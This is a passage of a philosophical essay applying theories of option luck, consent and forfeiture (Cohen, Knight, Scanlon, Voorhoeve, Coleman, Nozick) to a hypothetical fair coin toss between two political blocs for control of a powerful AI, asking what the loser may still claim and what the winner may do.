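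Butt says that people who expose themselves to the same amount of risk belong to the same "luck cohort". Only luck separates the winners and losers within a cohort, so inequality between them is unfair. Inequality between cohorts may be fair, such as when one person pays for an expedition to salvage a sunken ship and another declines to invest, or when one person buys twenty times as many lottery tickets as another. Cohen's example was perfectly even, so it left out everything that could have made the inequality fair. Oddly, Butt's view implies that a lopsided bet can have a fairer outcome than an even one.

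This reply does little to help A, because the two blocs ran the same risk for the same prizes and so belong to the same cohort. Butt suggests that gambles are easier to defend when they can add to the total, like the salvage expedition, than when they only move wealth from one person to another. The toss in version one can add to the total, since it makes 10,001 units available and the safe division only 8,000. But he also describes two farmers who try a new fertiliser, one on carrots and the other on potatoes. The first doubles her yield and the second loses her crop. He thinks the most obvious response is that this inequality is unfair too, even though the experiment might have increased the total harvest.

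The weaker principle also has a problem. Suppose the coin is weighted very slightly, so that B accepts a 50.1 per cent risk of losing and A accepts 49.9 per cent. The blocs are now in different luck cohorts, but it would be absurd if that made a gap of 9,999 units fair. Butt can answer that such a small difference is not morally relevant. He would then need a way to measure how relevant a difference is and how much inequality it can justify, which would bring back the proportionality he had dropped.

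### Redistribution after a gamble

How to describe the result is a separate question from what anybody may do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Fleurbaey's case of a motorcyclist who knows the dangers, rides without a helmet and is seriously injured. Fleurbaey thinks justice requires others to help the motorcyclist. The Encyclopedia also describes how followers of Dworkin and of Peter Vallentyne would respond.

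Dworkin's followers think that people who gamble accept the chance of losing. They would say that helping the motorcyclist is charity, and that forcing other people to pay for it would be unfair because he chose to ride without a helmet or insurance.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, argues that justice requires people to have equally good opportunities at the start of their lives. He values a person's opportunities by considering all the chances and choices ahead of them together. A society could make these opportunities equally valuable and then either let all later luck stand or pool the results. Either scheme would satisfy equality, so Vallentyne prefers whichever gives people the more valuable opportunities. In an example about brute luck, everyone has a 90 per cent chance of 100 units and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, which is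 worth 90 on average. If pooling were so expensive to administer that everyone would end up with 10 units, it would be unjust.

According to the Encyclopedia, Vallentyne applies a similar test to chosen gambles. Justice permits compensating losers if the rule is public before anyone plays, and requires such a rule when it makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable. That is most likely when people dislike risk and pooling is cheap. So neither refusing to help the motorcyclist nor taxing other people to help him would be unjust, provided that everyone knew the rule in advance. Advance notice makes a sharing rule part of the gamble, whereas a rule introduced after the result takes from the winner something the original rules let them keep.

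For the two blocs, the advance rule might be a fuller version of the insurance clause, under which the winner hands over enough to make their shares equal. If the transfer wastes nothing, each bloc is certain of 5,000.5 units. This makes the draw worth no more to a linear bloc, but raises its worth from about 2,550 units to 5,000.5 for a square-root bloc and from 100 to 5,000.5 for a logarithmic one. If sharing wasted anything, a linear bloc would prefer the bare toss, but a square-root bloc would accept the rule even if nearly half of the total were wasted, and a logarithmic bloc even if almost 98 per cent were. By Vallentyne's test, justice therefore requires the sharing rule between two cautious blocs but not between two linear ones. He leaves open how to value opportunities, but warns that simple averages ignore the possibility that aversion to risk is rational when a whole life is at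 stake.

If the agreement contained no sharing rule, B can't demand one after losing. B can say that the terms should have included one, which is an objection to the stakes.

The Encyclopedia also raises a serious objection to the idea that equal starting opportunities are enough. If a caste society assigned babies to castes by a fair lottery, they would have equal initial opportunities, but the society would still seem unjust, and it is far from clear that the lottery would make it less so. The draw for control of the AI is similar, since it offers equal chances of very unequal positions. Unlike the babies, A and B chose to enter. But if the objection to a caste society is that nobody should hold such power over other people, it also applies to the draw, even if the coin is fair.

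### Knight's case for undoing chosen luck

A third position holds that losing a chosen gamble is as unjust as suffering bad brute luck. Shlomi Segall named this view all-luck egalitarianism, although, as Knight notes, Segall does not hold it. The reasoning is that a gambler chooses to toss the coin but not how it lands. If egalitarians object to people being worse off through causes they are not responsible for, they should also object when someone is worse off because of how the coin lands.

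Knight argues for the view in three stages. The first concerns dominant gambles, such as the one that left Lucky with 200 units and Unlucky with 100. Dworkin had two reasons for compensating a person who goes blind through bad luck: the blind person didn't take a risk that others declined, and nobody needed to run that risk uncompensated in order to live as they wished. Knight points out that both reasons apply equally to Unlucky, so an egalitarian who compensates the blind person should also compensate Unlucky.

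The legal theorist Daniel Markovits defended gambling results by arguing that gamblers accept, and even intend, that some will do better than others. Letting the results stand would then be a form of solidarity among them. Knight replies that Lucky and Unlucky expressed no such intention. They took the only reasonable option, so we can infer only that they were reasonable.

In the second stage, Knight considers whether a small change could save the standard view. One version would compensate only the losers of dominant gambles, and another only those who gambled reluctantly, but under both, a trivial change in the payoffs could decide whether a person has any claim. A third would compensate people for losses they could not reasonably have been expected to avoid. Knight objects that nobody has said exactly what counts as reasonable, and that a state applying the test would have to tell some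 losers they had fallen short of its expectations.

Knight thinks replacing the cut-off with a sliding scale would not help either. Suppose two enthusiastic gamblers each take a bet that pays 200 with 95 per cent probability and 100 otherwise. By refusing, the first could have had 160 for certain and the second 150. Both lose and get 100. On a sliding scale, the first woman gets less compensation because her alternative was better, even though each would have gambled with either alternative.

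The third stage presents all-luck egalitarianism as the remaining option. Knight defines option luck as the outcome of a choice minus its expected value, and proposes to remove it by giving people the expected value of their choices. Lucky and Unlucky each made a choice with an expected value of $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 200 = 195$ units, but they have only 300 units between them. In a shortage, Knight would cut everyone's entitlement by the same percentage, so each would get 150.

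On Knight's view, different choices can still lead to unequal shares. If an inventor takes the same gamble while her twin procrastinates and gets a guaranteed 100 units, the inventor is entitled to almost twice as much, whether or not her invention works. The view also distinguishes between Stephanie, who buys solid stocks with a 1 per cent risk of losing her home, and Fiona, who sets fire to her house with a 99 per cent risk of losing it. If both become homeless, the standard view offers neither of them anything in the name of equality, while Knight's view, which seems right, offers Stephanie far more than Fiona.

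The first stage of Knight's argument is convincing, but the second proves less than he needs. Rejecting three repairs doesn't rule out other positions, such as Cohen's view that the result is unfair but legitimate. Knight replies in a footnote that the inequality between Lucky and Unlucky is no more legitimate than it is fair, since no rational person would have declined the gamble.

But people are bound by bargains that they would have been foolish to refuse. A homeowner who accepts an excellent offer still has to hand over the keys. Lucky and Unlucky also placed separate bets, and neither promised to let the other keep anything. A and B did make such a promise, and legitimacy in Cohen's sense comes from that kind of agreement. The lack of legitimacy between Lucky and Unlucky is therefore no evidence that a draw between two parties who agreed to it would lack legitimacy.

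The hardest case for Knight's view comes from Richard Arneson. Two people with equal prospects bet a great deal of money on a game of pure chance. The winner invests the money sensibly and the loser never recovers. Arneson thinks that society has no reason to correct this. Knight admits that his view has little intuitive appeal here, but suggests that our intuition may reflect the good that comes from letting people take risks, including business risks, rather than a concern for equality. All-luck egalitarians can accept that this good sometimes outweighs equality.

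Knight's explanation doesn't fit a draw between two blocs with logarithmic utility. Moving 1,000 units from A to B would help B far more than it would harm A, so a concern for welfare favours sharing. Anyone who still thinks A may keep the 1,000 units must have another reason, and the obvious one is that B agreed. Knight chooses only between egalitarian and welfare-based intuitions, and so leaves out agreement, which is the main thing B gave.

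The choices that Knight wants to respect also depend on whether people expect his principle to apply. A logarithmic bloc refuses the toss in version one because it is afraid of ending up with 1 unit. If it knew that everyone would receive the expected value of their choices, the toss would be worth a certain 5,000.5 units and the bloc would accept it. Applied without notice, the principle would give those who gambled 5,000.5 units each, at no risk, while a bloc that had prudently refused a similar toss would get only 4,000. Vallentyne avoids this by requiring notice. He also objects that the all-luck view, which he calls equality of luck, would always undo the results of chosen lotteries, however much people valued the freedom to enter them.

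### How people judge gambles already taken

Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, ran what they believed was the first experiment on how people judge the fairness of risk-taking. It tested whether people mainly consider the opportunities everyone had beforehand or the results afterwards. Many participants considered only the opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution after the results were known. Many also distinguished inequalities due to different luck from those due to different choices, which is roughly the distinction Butt draws between luck cohorts. These findings held both for people with a stake in the outcome and for impartial spectators, so self-interest can't fully explain them.

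Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, studied whether the same person judges differently before and after some of the uncertainty is resolved. Their 702 participants, at the University of California, San Diego, each divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, after a computer had already assigned another ten. One of the twenty tickets, drawn at random, won a $10 donation for the family that held it. If the computer had given eight tickets to one family and two to the other, a participant could equalize their chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second.

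In the main part of the experiment, participants first assigned their tickets in several rounds. For some rounds, they then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, but not which family held it, and were unexpectedly allowed to reassign their tickets. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so equal chances now meant five tickets for each family. By far the most common pattern was to equalize the overall chances first and then switch to five each, which happened in 44.3 per cent of 478 pairs of decisions. In 17.2 per cent, the participant equalized the overall chances and chose not to change anything later.

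Switching undermines the original aim. In the simplest case, one family holds all ten of the computer's tickets, and the participant gives the other ten to the second family so that each has a 50 per cent chance. If the participant splits those ten equally whenever one of them is the winner, the first family's overall chance rises to 75 per cent. Participants who switched didn't mention this tension when the researchers asked for their reasons, and several wrote that they had followed the same reasoning both times.

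A further 72 participants could give up the opportunity to revise before they knew whether they would want it. They chose to give it up in 40.6 per cent of cases, chose to keep it in 30.2 per cent, and were indifferent in the rest. People who tended to switch were keener than others to keep it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally at the moment of deciding, and that most people who switch don't regard switching as a temptation to resist.

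They contrast this attitude with a story told by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat that she can't divide, so she tosses a coin for it, and her daughter Abby wins. Her son Ben points out that she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat, so by her own standards she should toss again. She tells him he has had his chance. B's plea after losing the draw is much like Ben's. Cohen would agree with the mother that Ben can't demand another toss, but he would also agree with Ben that the result isn't fair.

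In the ticket experiment, unlike the draw, the Kenyan families had chosen nothing, and no family had yet won when participants changed their minds. It is better evidence about how people respond to unchosen luck than about how they would treat a party that had agreed to a gamble. *Just Luck* is closer to the second case. Neither experiment can settle who is right, because both record what people judge to be fair, and a common judgement may be mistaken. But the results suggest that a draw could lose public support once it had a loser. Andreoni and colleagues warn that a society of people who change their minds this way might adopt policies to promote equal opportunity and then undo them by consensus once it knew who had won.

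### Why A might share anyway

Suppose that B signed freely, the coin was fair and the agreement had no sharing rule. If Cohen is right, B has no just grievance about having lost. A may still have a reason to give something back, because B's inability to complain affects what B may demand, and A can have reasons to act that don't depend on anyone's demands.

One such reason is that the gap is unfair, as Cohen and Knight both believe. Another is that A could narrow it by giving up very little. If A gave B 100 of its 10,000 units, A would lose 1 per cent of its holdings and B would go from 1 unit to 101. On the logarithmic scale, A's score would fall from 4 to about 3.996 and B's would rise from 0 to about 2.004. Even someone who thinks the result entirely just could see this as a strong case for generosity. A linear bloc's score would rise by exactly as much as A's fell, so the case for helping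 it would have to rest on fairness.

Most of the debate about redistribution concerns what a state may do to its citizens, but once A controls the AI there may be no state above it. Butt reports that Cohen thought gambling winnings might be more legitimately taxable than earnings, and that a winner might have less right to bequeath them. Even if nobody can tax A, it could treat its title as weaker than if it had built the system alone, and so decline to pass its control on to its successors for ever. Butt would apply Cohen's suggestion more readily to bets that only transfer wealth than to risks that create it, so the suggestion fits version one less well, because the toss there produces more than the safe division would have.

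The result of the toss is also legitimate at most between A and B. An outcome is legitimate only if no one has a just grievance against it, and C, who never agreed to the toss, may still have one. Cohen's example doesn't show this limit because it involves only two people. If A has resources to give away, it may have to answer C's claims before it considers being generous to B.

B can ask A to share and can give good reasons. But if A refuses, B may not sabotage the AI or withhold the access codes it promised to hand over, because that would enforce a claim B gave up when it signed.

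## Agreeing to a risk and agreeing to the loss

The claims B gave up by signing depend on what it agreed to. One simple answer is that it agreed to the loss. Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication*, held that anyone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, so long as there was no fraud or duress.

Posner, an American legal scholar, used this point in arguing that judges should favour the rules that do most to increase a society's total wealth. Such rules leave some people worse off, and a critic can object that those people never agreed to them. Posner replied that many of these people had received compensation in advance. For example, a business owner may fail because a competitor brings out a better product, but the profits that drew the owner into the trade included extra for that risk. Economists call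 this ex ante compensation, and Posner treated it as a form of consent.

In *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), published in the same volume of the *Hofstra Law Review*, the philosopher Jules Coleman replied to him that consenting to a risk is not consenting to the loss. Coleman didn't infer that ticket holders should get their money back. The loss may still fairly fall on the person who took the risk, but the justification is fairness rather than consent to the loss.

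His example is a house that costs less because it is in a high-crime district. Suppose the discount is $20,000 and the buyer knows the reason for it. Burglars then take $15,000 worth of belongings. The buyer can't go back to the seller for a bigger discount, or ask people who paid full price in a safer district to share the loss. But the buyer did not consent to the burglary, and can demand the belongings back from the burglars.

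The discount compensates the buyer for a higher risk, and Coleman adds that accepting compensation is not consenting either. Each can happen without the other. Someone who takes your car and leaves its full price in an envelope has compensated you without your consent, and someone who gives a car away has consented without compensation. *Consent*, a book chapter critical of Posner, argues that his scheme in effect auctions resources to the highest bidder and rests on a weakened concept of consent.

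Coleman's house example is a better argument against Posner's general theory than against his remark about lottery tickets. A burglar breaks the rules, whereas a lottery seller who keeps the price of a losing ticket follows rules the buyer accepted. The buyer agreed that the seller could keep the money if another number came up, without choosing to lose. B likewise agreed only that A should control the AI if the coin fell A's way, which it did. So Posner is nearly right about the toss itself. Coleman's distinction matters more for what could go wrong around the toss, such as A cheating or abusing its control of the AI, because B may have foreseen those wrongs without permitting them.

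### The hazardous-waste case

Coleman's answer does not explain why the buyer of the cheap house can't pass on a loss the buyer did not consent to. In *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Oxford lectures, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses one example to compare two explanations.

A town's officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes because it will otherwise seep into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people, but anyone who stays indoors and away from the site is safe. The officials fence off the old and new sites, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and do the work when few people are about. They also use signs, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks to tell everyone to stay indoors. Scanlon stipulates that nobody could reasonably have asked them to do more. Some people still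 suffer lung damage, and four of them are useful to compare.

- A man somehow never hears any of the warnings and goes out for his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings but doesn't take them seriously. She wants to see how the work is done, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
- Another person finds that the day is perfect for an outdoor project she cares about. She thinks about her age and her health, decides that finishing the project is worth the risk, and goes out.
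- A man hears the warning and forgets it. He is exercising in his yard, breathing hard, when the trucks go by.

The man on his walk has no claim against the town only because there is a limit to the trouble that officials must take over any one person, whereas the woman on the fence seems to have no claim because she knew the danger and went anyway. On what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, she "laid down her right to complain of the harm she suffered". This view is close to the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that no wrong is done to someone who is willing.

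On the Forfeiture View, someone who takes a risk can't complain about the result because she knowingly passed up the alternative, whether or not that was a mistake. Scanlon shows that the woman's foolishness is irrelevant by comparing her with the person with the project, who decided carefully and quite possibly correctly but is just as responsible for what happens to her.

Scanlon prefers the Value of Choice view. He holds that a social arrangement is legitimate only if it can be justified to everyone it affects, on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. People can reasonably insist that what happens to them depend on their own choices, because this is often valuable to them. Ordering for yourself in a restaurant makes you more likely to enjoy the meal. Choosing an anniversary present yourself gives it a meaning it would otherwise lack, and being allowed to choose can be a sign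 that other people regard you as competent. These benefits depend on the conditions under which you choose. A diner who is drunk or knows nothing about the cuisine may do better to let a friend order.

None of the townspeople wants the opportunity to breathe the chemical, so the warnings, like the fences, are valuable only because they make injury less likely. On Scanlon's view, if the town gives people a good enough opportunity to avoid the danger and takes the other precautions too, it has done enough for them, and they are responsible for what happens afterwards. The Forfeiture View instead makes their responsibility depend entirely on the choice they made.

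### Scanlon's case against forfeiture

Scanlon argues that he can explain the difference between the walker and the fence-climber without appealing to forfeiture. People want control over the risks they face. The town did as much for the walker as anyone could expect, but it did not manage to give him that control. The town did give it to the fence-climber, and although she used it badly, she was in as good a position as one could ask for.

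Scanlon thinks that if the town properly warned the man who forgot, he can't complain any more than the woman can. This is a problem for the Forfeiture View, because the man never decided to take the risk. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, points out that the case doesn't refute the view. The view is that a knowing choice is *sufficient* for losing one's complaint, which could be true even if people can also lose their complaints in other ways, such as by negligence.

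In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon added the case of a fourteen-year-old who signs a long-term contract without an adult's advice. The contract shouldn't be binding, even though the teenager could have refused to sign. Scanlon's explanation is that fourteen-year-olds are very likely to choose badly. Voorhoeve replies that a defender of forfeiture can require the person to have enough knowledge, experience and self-control that we can reasonably expect them to look after themselves. Fourteen-year-olds, unlike adults, normally don't meet these conditions.

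Scanlon rejects the more fundamental argument that people can't object to a policy because of harms they could easily have avoided, for example by staying indoors. He argues that we assess policies in advance and for many occasions, and we know that we often choose badly, sometimes knowingly, so it isn't unreasonable to want some protection against our own mistakes.

Scanlon also explains why forfeiture seems so plausible. By the time anyone chooses, the laws, fences and warnings are already in place, and the choice is the last thing needed to justify the result. People easily overlook these conditions because they were there all along. Defenders of forfeiture do consider the conditions, but only to ask whether they made the choice involuntary. Scanlon thinks this misses cases in which someone chose fully voluntarily, but from a position that nobody should have been left in.

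This seems right to me as a criticism of forfeiture on its own, but Voorhoeve's

 own objections suggest that Scanlon's replacement needs repair too.

### Warnings that don't help

Voorhoeve changes the example so that the town must choose between two warning campaigns. The standard campaign reaches everybody, but officials can predict that it will make one resident, Curious, so inquisitive that she visits the site and gets severe, incurable emphysema. The vivid campaign uses pictures alarming enough to keep even Curious at home, but it costs more per leaflet, so another resident, Walker, will receive no warning, go for a stroll and get the same disease. Voorhoeve expects most people to favour the standard campaign, because Curious could avoid the harm by choosing well and Walker could not.

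Scanlon's view does not easily support that judgement. A warning is valuable here only if it makes injury less likely, and the standard warning gave Curious the idea of going. Scanlon answered in 1998 that we should ask what people in general have reason to want, which includes the warning. He gave the practical reason that finding out everybody's individual needs and circumstances would take a lot of resources. Voorhoeve replies that the officials already know how the population will respond to each campaign. Governments routinely collect such information, for instance when they replace written warnings on cigarette packets with pictures.

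Scanlon's practical reason is even weaker when there are only two blocs, because A may know a great deal about how B makes decisions. If A knows that B's leader can't resist a wager, A can hardly defend the toss by saying that most governments would have considered the offer calmly.

Voorhoeve still rejects the Forfeiture View. He imagines a third policy, under which the town covers the site and cuts emissions so far that exposure causes only a week's cough. Curious stays at home because there is nothing to see. The cover uses up the money that would have paid for warnings, so Walker again hears nothing, goes out and gets the cough. The Forfeiture View implies that the town should reject the cover, because Walker could complain about his cough but Curious could not complain about her emphysema. Voorhoeve finds this unacceptable, and it's hard to disagree. Curious's ability to avoid the disease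 is a reason to give her claim less weight, but not to ignore it.

He proposes to judge people's opportunities by the outcomes they can reach and by how well placed they are, given their dispositions, to reach the good ones. An opportunity to ruin oneself is a danger that grows with the size of the harm and the strength of the temptation. Curious, who gets the standard warning, is better off than Walker, who gets none, because she has a real chance to stay well. But she is worse off than a resident who isn't tempted to visit the site.

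The same reasoning applies to the terms of a draw. Suppose mediators are drafting the agreement in version one and know that some governments will give up a safe 4,000 units because they feel lucky. The mediators could guarantee the loser 500 units, which would reduce the winner's prize by 5 per cent. If the Forfeiture View were correct, the ruin of an overconfident loser would carry no weight against that reduction. On Voorhoeve's view it carries considerable weight, because the harm is enormous and the temptation is predictable.

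### Signing without meaning it

A defender of forfeiture might say that some losses are so serious that people must actually have agreed to them, and that having had a chance to object is not enough. On this view, nobody should lose half their income because they missed a chance to object.

Scanlon (2013) discusses this idea in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, using the joking example of someone who hurriedly clicks "Agree" on unread software terms and later wonders whether they promised half their income to Bill Gates. On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, people have a basic moral power to give up a right by deciding to. On this view, the user keeps their right to the income because they never decided to give it up.

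Scanlon thinks the will-based view gets ordinary cases wrong. Suppose a gym is closing and tells its members it will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. A member means to collect his shoes and racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the owners may dispose of them. Or suppose a climber signs a waiver for injuries on a climbing wall without reading it properly, because he is trying to impress the woman beside him. The waiver can still be valid if he should reasonably have understood what he was signing.

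He accepts that marriage, or handing over a large amount of property, may require explicit and deliberate consent, but he thinks the Value of Choice view explains why. When the stakes are very high, an opportunity to object may not protect people well enough, and requiring explicit consent protects them better. The requirement also has limits, because other people need to know when they can rely on an agreement, and they couldn't if "I didn't really mean it" always worked as an excuse.

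This explanation suits the draw well. It would not be enough for A to send B a notice that it will toss a coin for B's future unless B objects by April 1. A similar notice is enough for a pair of old shoes, but B is staking nearly everything it has. B must sign, and A should make sure that B's negotiators know what the signature commits them to. But once B has signed with that protection, it can't escape the agreement by saying that its negotiators were thinking about something else, especially if A has already shut down its own AI programme, relying on the deal.

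### What B's signature does

On the Forfeiture View, B gave up its complaint by signing, because it knew the odds and the prizes and could have refused. This is straightforward in version one, since Voorhoeve describes forfeiture as freely passing up a reasonable option that would have avoided the harm, and B passed up a safe 4,000 units.

Version two is less straightforward because B had no such option. If B had refused the toss, it would have faced a race with a 55 per cent chance of the same loss. B knowingly passed up only a worse gamble, so strictly speaking it has forfeited only the right to complain that it never got to race. If B still has to accept the result, the reason must be that it *promised* to. A party that signs an agreement to hold a draw both runs a risk and makes a promise, and these are different acts.

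Scanlon's 1986 lectures allow for this difference. He thinks forfeiture is real, but that particular institutions and principles create it, including those that govern promises. His main example is criminal punishment. People who commit crimes give up their right not to suffer the penalty, because a justified system of law attaches that penalty to the crime. In the waste case, lung damage is an unwanted side effect that the town would gladly prevent, not a penalty that the policy attaches to any act.

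In this respect the draw is more like punishment than waste removal, because the agreement deliberately assigns almost everything to one bloc and almost nothing to the other. Scanlon believes that deliberate harm is usually harder to justify than a failure to prevent harm, so the terms of a draw have to meet a higher standard than the town's precautions did. If the terms meet that standard, B does give something up by signing. Signing can't make up for terms that fall short, because the rule that people must keep such agreements was never justified for agreements with those terms.

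On Scanlon's view, the quality of the choice that A offered B therefore comes first. In version one the choice was good, because B had time and information and could have had 4,000 units by saying no. Even a logarithmic bloc that signed by mistake had the kind of opportunity most parties would want, though Voorhoeve would add that A should not have exploited a weakness it knew about.

In version two, the answer depends on why B could not have a share. Scanlon says that people can reasonably reject arrangements that hold them to choices made under extremely unfavourable conditions, if others could have improved those conditions without great sacrifice. If nobody could have enforced a division, A had nothing better to offer, and B can't blame A for the poor options B faced. Now suppose that a division would have worked and given each bloc 4,000 units, but A refused to discuss it. If A has logarithmic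 values, sharing would have suited it far better than the toss. If A has linear values, sharing would have left it about 1,000 units worse off on average, a fifth of what the toss was worth to it. That is a real loss, but B faced an even chance of losing everything and could fairly say that A should have accepted the smaller loss.

On this view, a signature given under poor conditions may still settle a little. Scanlon points out that having poor alternatives or a false belief makes a choice less valuable but doesn't automatically cancel the obligation that follows from it. We also have to ask how recognising an exception would burden other people. If B could withdraw after the toss merely by showing that its negotiators had been tired, A would have given up its own programme for a promise that B could break whenever it lost.

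Voorhoeve's proposal is harder to apply to version two. When people can't reasonably be expected to choose differently, he looks only at how they end up. No sensible bloc would have preferred the race, so B seems to be in Walker's position, and its loss should count in full. But none of Voorhoeve's cases involves a coin toss. "How B ends up" could mean the 1 unit it has now, if we judge fairness by results, or the even chance it had when it signed, if we judge by prospects.

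The Forfeiture View and Scanlon's view also differ if A had secretly arranged to hold the toss whatever B said, and B, unaware of this, signed gladly. Scanlon discusses a similar example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which an addict who couldn't resist a drug is happy to take it. The addict gets what he wants, but the result does not depend on his choice in the way that Scanlon's view requires. B likewise got the draw it wanted but had no power to refuse it. It would be odd for B to demand its old share back on that ground alone, since it would have signed even if it could have refused. But it can still object that A had taken away its right to say no.

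### The five complaints again

The two views agree about some of the complaints that B might make after losing and disagree about others.

| B's complaint | On the Forfeiture View | On the Value of Choice view |
|---|---|---|
| Being entered in the draw | Gone if B signed knowingly and freely | Gone if B had a good enough opportunity to refuse |
| How A ran the toss | Remains | Remains |
| The size of the stakes | Gone if B knew them and there was a good reason for them | Gone if A could not have offered better terms at reasonable cost |
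| Losing | Gone if B signed knowingly and freely, and the toss was fair | Gone if the opportunity, the terms and the toss were all good enough |
| What A does after winning | Remains, except for what B knowingly accepted | Remains, except for what B should have understood it was accepting |

The complaint about a crooked toss survives on both views, because B accepted only the risk of losing a fair one.

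The two views disagree less about the stakes than one might expect. Voorhoeve thinks that a defender of forfeiture should let people complain if there was no good reason to attach the harm to the option they chose. The town had a good reason, because it could not move the waste without releasing some of the chemical. A would need a reason why the loser should end up with only 1 unit. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs have one, because a smaller share of the universe is worthless to either of them. Two blocs with logarithmic utility that could have split the resources have no such reason, and the fact that B knew the terms does not give them one.

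On either view, B has no complaint about losing if the toss was fair, the stakes were defensible and B had a good opportunity to refuse. This is compatible with Cohen's claim that the result is unfair, because he also thought the loser of a freely chosen bet had no just grievance.

### What the winner may do

The last complaint concerns what A does with the AI. B agreed that the winner would direct it, and that agreement would be pointless if A could not pursue aims that B dislikes. So B can't object merely because A builds things for its own people and ignores B's wishes. B also can't demand a vote on each decision, because that would give it back the control that it staked.

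Other uses of the AI go beyond anything B accepted. If A uses the AI to spy on B's citizens or overthrow its government, B can object that agreeing to lose control of a machine did not mean agreeing to lose its independence. In Scanlon's example, a climber's waiver covers the ordinary dangers of a climbing wall but leaves the owner liable for negligence. Similarly, an agreement that A will direct the AI need not excuse A for harming B by running the system carelessly.

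Under Coleman's distinction, A can't justify abusing the AI by replying that B could foresee it. Anyone who hands a rival control of a very powerful AI knows that the rival may abuse it, but that knowledge doesn't give the rival a right to do so. The buyer of the cheap house also foresaw the danger and paid less because of it, but the discount doesn't give the burglar permission to steal. What B foresaw may still explain why it should have bargained for safeguards.

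A's better reply is that vague limits would cheat the winner. In version one A staked a safe 4,000 units for the chance of full control, and it would have staked less if the loser could later dispute every use of the AI as outside the agreement. Scanlon's concern about reliance supports A, since people who make agreements need to know what they can rely on. The sensible remedy is to write the limits down before the toss, when neither bloc knows which will need the protection. With even odds, each is as likely to benefit from a limit as to be bound by it.

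Suppose instead that the agreement explicitly allows the winner to use the AI for anything at all. On the Forfeiture View, B would seem to have given up all its complaints about A's conduct towards it. On Scanlon's view, the clause must also be one that nobody in B's position could reasonably reject, and "anything at all" is very hard to defend on that standard. Even if the clause is valid between the blocs, it can't permit A to mistreat C, because B can give up only its own claims, not those of C's people.

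B may also keep a claim to be helped. Scanlon says that the woman who climbed the fence has no right to further protection from the chemicals, but keeps a right to treatment or rescue unless a justified policy removes it. If losing the toss left B's people without food or medicine, B could ask for emergency aid without disputing the result, and A would be the obvious party to ask. This is a smaller claim than a share of the winnings. B would have the same claim if a drought had caused the shortage, and an agreement about who directs the AI does not waive it.

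## Agreement under threat or in desperation

In version two, B signs because the alternative is a race that it would probably lose. Whether that pressure weakens B's agreement may depend on its source. A might have started the race to make B sign. Another state might have threatened B with war unless it joined the draw. Or the race might have grown out of years of rivalry, so that neither bloc could stop without losing to the other. B could face the same odds in all three cases, and a calculation based only on the odds, such as Sandbu's, would treat them alike. But B seems to have a much stronger complaint against a rival that started the race on purpose than against one that is caught in it too.

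### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern debate about coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis. One party coerces another when it announces that it will make some action less attractive, and the other believes this and gives up the action partly for that reason. A robber who says "your money or your life" does this to a passer-by who would like to keep her money. But a travel agent who gives holidays only to people who pay also makes keeping one's money less attractive. Only the robber makes a person who refuses worse off than she would otherwise have been. "Otherwise" refers to a baseline, the situation we compare with the result of refusing.

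Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Nozick considered two baselines for telling threats from offers. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morally ought to happen. They usually agree, but Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and the slave would obviously prefer the moral one.

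Michael Gorr suggested that preferences should set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company would be coercing anyone it threatened to cut off for not paying. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard defence of the moral baseline, used a two-part test. The proposer must threaten to make the other party worse off than it ought to be, and the threat must leave that party no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers meets the first requirement but would normally fail the second.

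Suppose A tells B, "Toss the coin, or we race." If the race was coming anyway, A is offering B something better than it would have had. But if B was entitled to a safe division worth 4,000 units and is a logarithmic bloc, A's words are a threat, because refusing the toss would leave B with a race it values at about 63 units. The case is stranger if B is a linear bloc, because it values the race at about 4,501 units and by that measure would be better off refusing the toss than receiving the division.

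We therefore need a view of what the two blocs owe each other before we can tell whether A has threatened B. A is not obviously obliged to share an AI that it could build alone. Building a better system than a rival's is ordinary competition, but exposing the rival to a ruinous war goes beyond that.

Some philosophers prefer to define coercion without moral terms. Kiener points out that they can say a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, even though the threat is legitimate. But they often admit that their definitions don't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. Since the question here is whether B keeps a complaint, the moral baseline is more useful, even though it requires first settling what B was entitled to.

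### A race that A started

Suppose that A and B could have divided control safely, but A walked out of the talks and began racing so that B would have to accept a draw. By Wertheimer's test, A has coerced B. A can't defend itself by saying that the draw was better for B than the race, because there would have been no race without A.

Suppose instead that each bloc would have stopped if it could have been sure that the other had stopped too, but neither could check. B still faces a 55 per cent chance of total loss, but A has taken nothing that B was entitled to, and A faces the same danger. B may regret the situation, but it has no complaint against A about having been entered in the draw.

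Some cases fall in between. A might have started racing for reasons unrelated to a draw, and could now stop safely but prefers not to. Or it might have started the race in secret and let B believe that nobody could prevent it. That would not be a threat in Nozick's sense, because A announced nothing. David Zimmerman's account fits these cases better. He argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it is actively keeping the other from something better, as when an employer offers badly paid work while preventing the worker from finding a job elsewhere.

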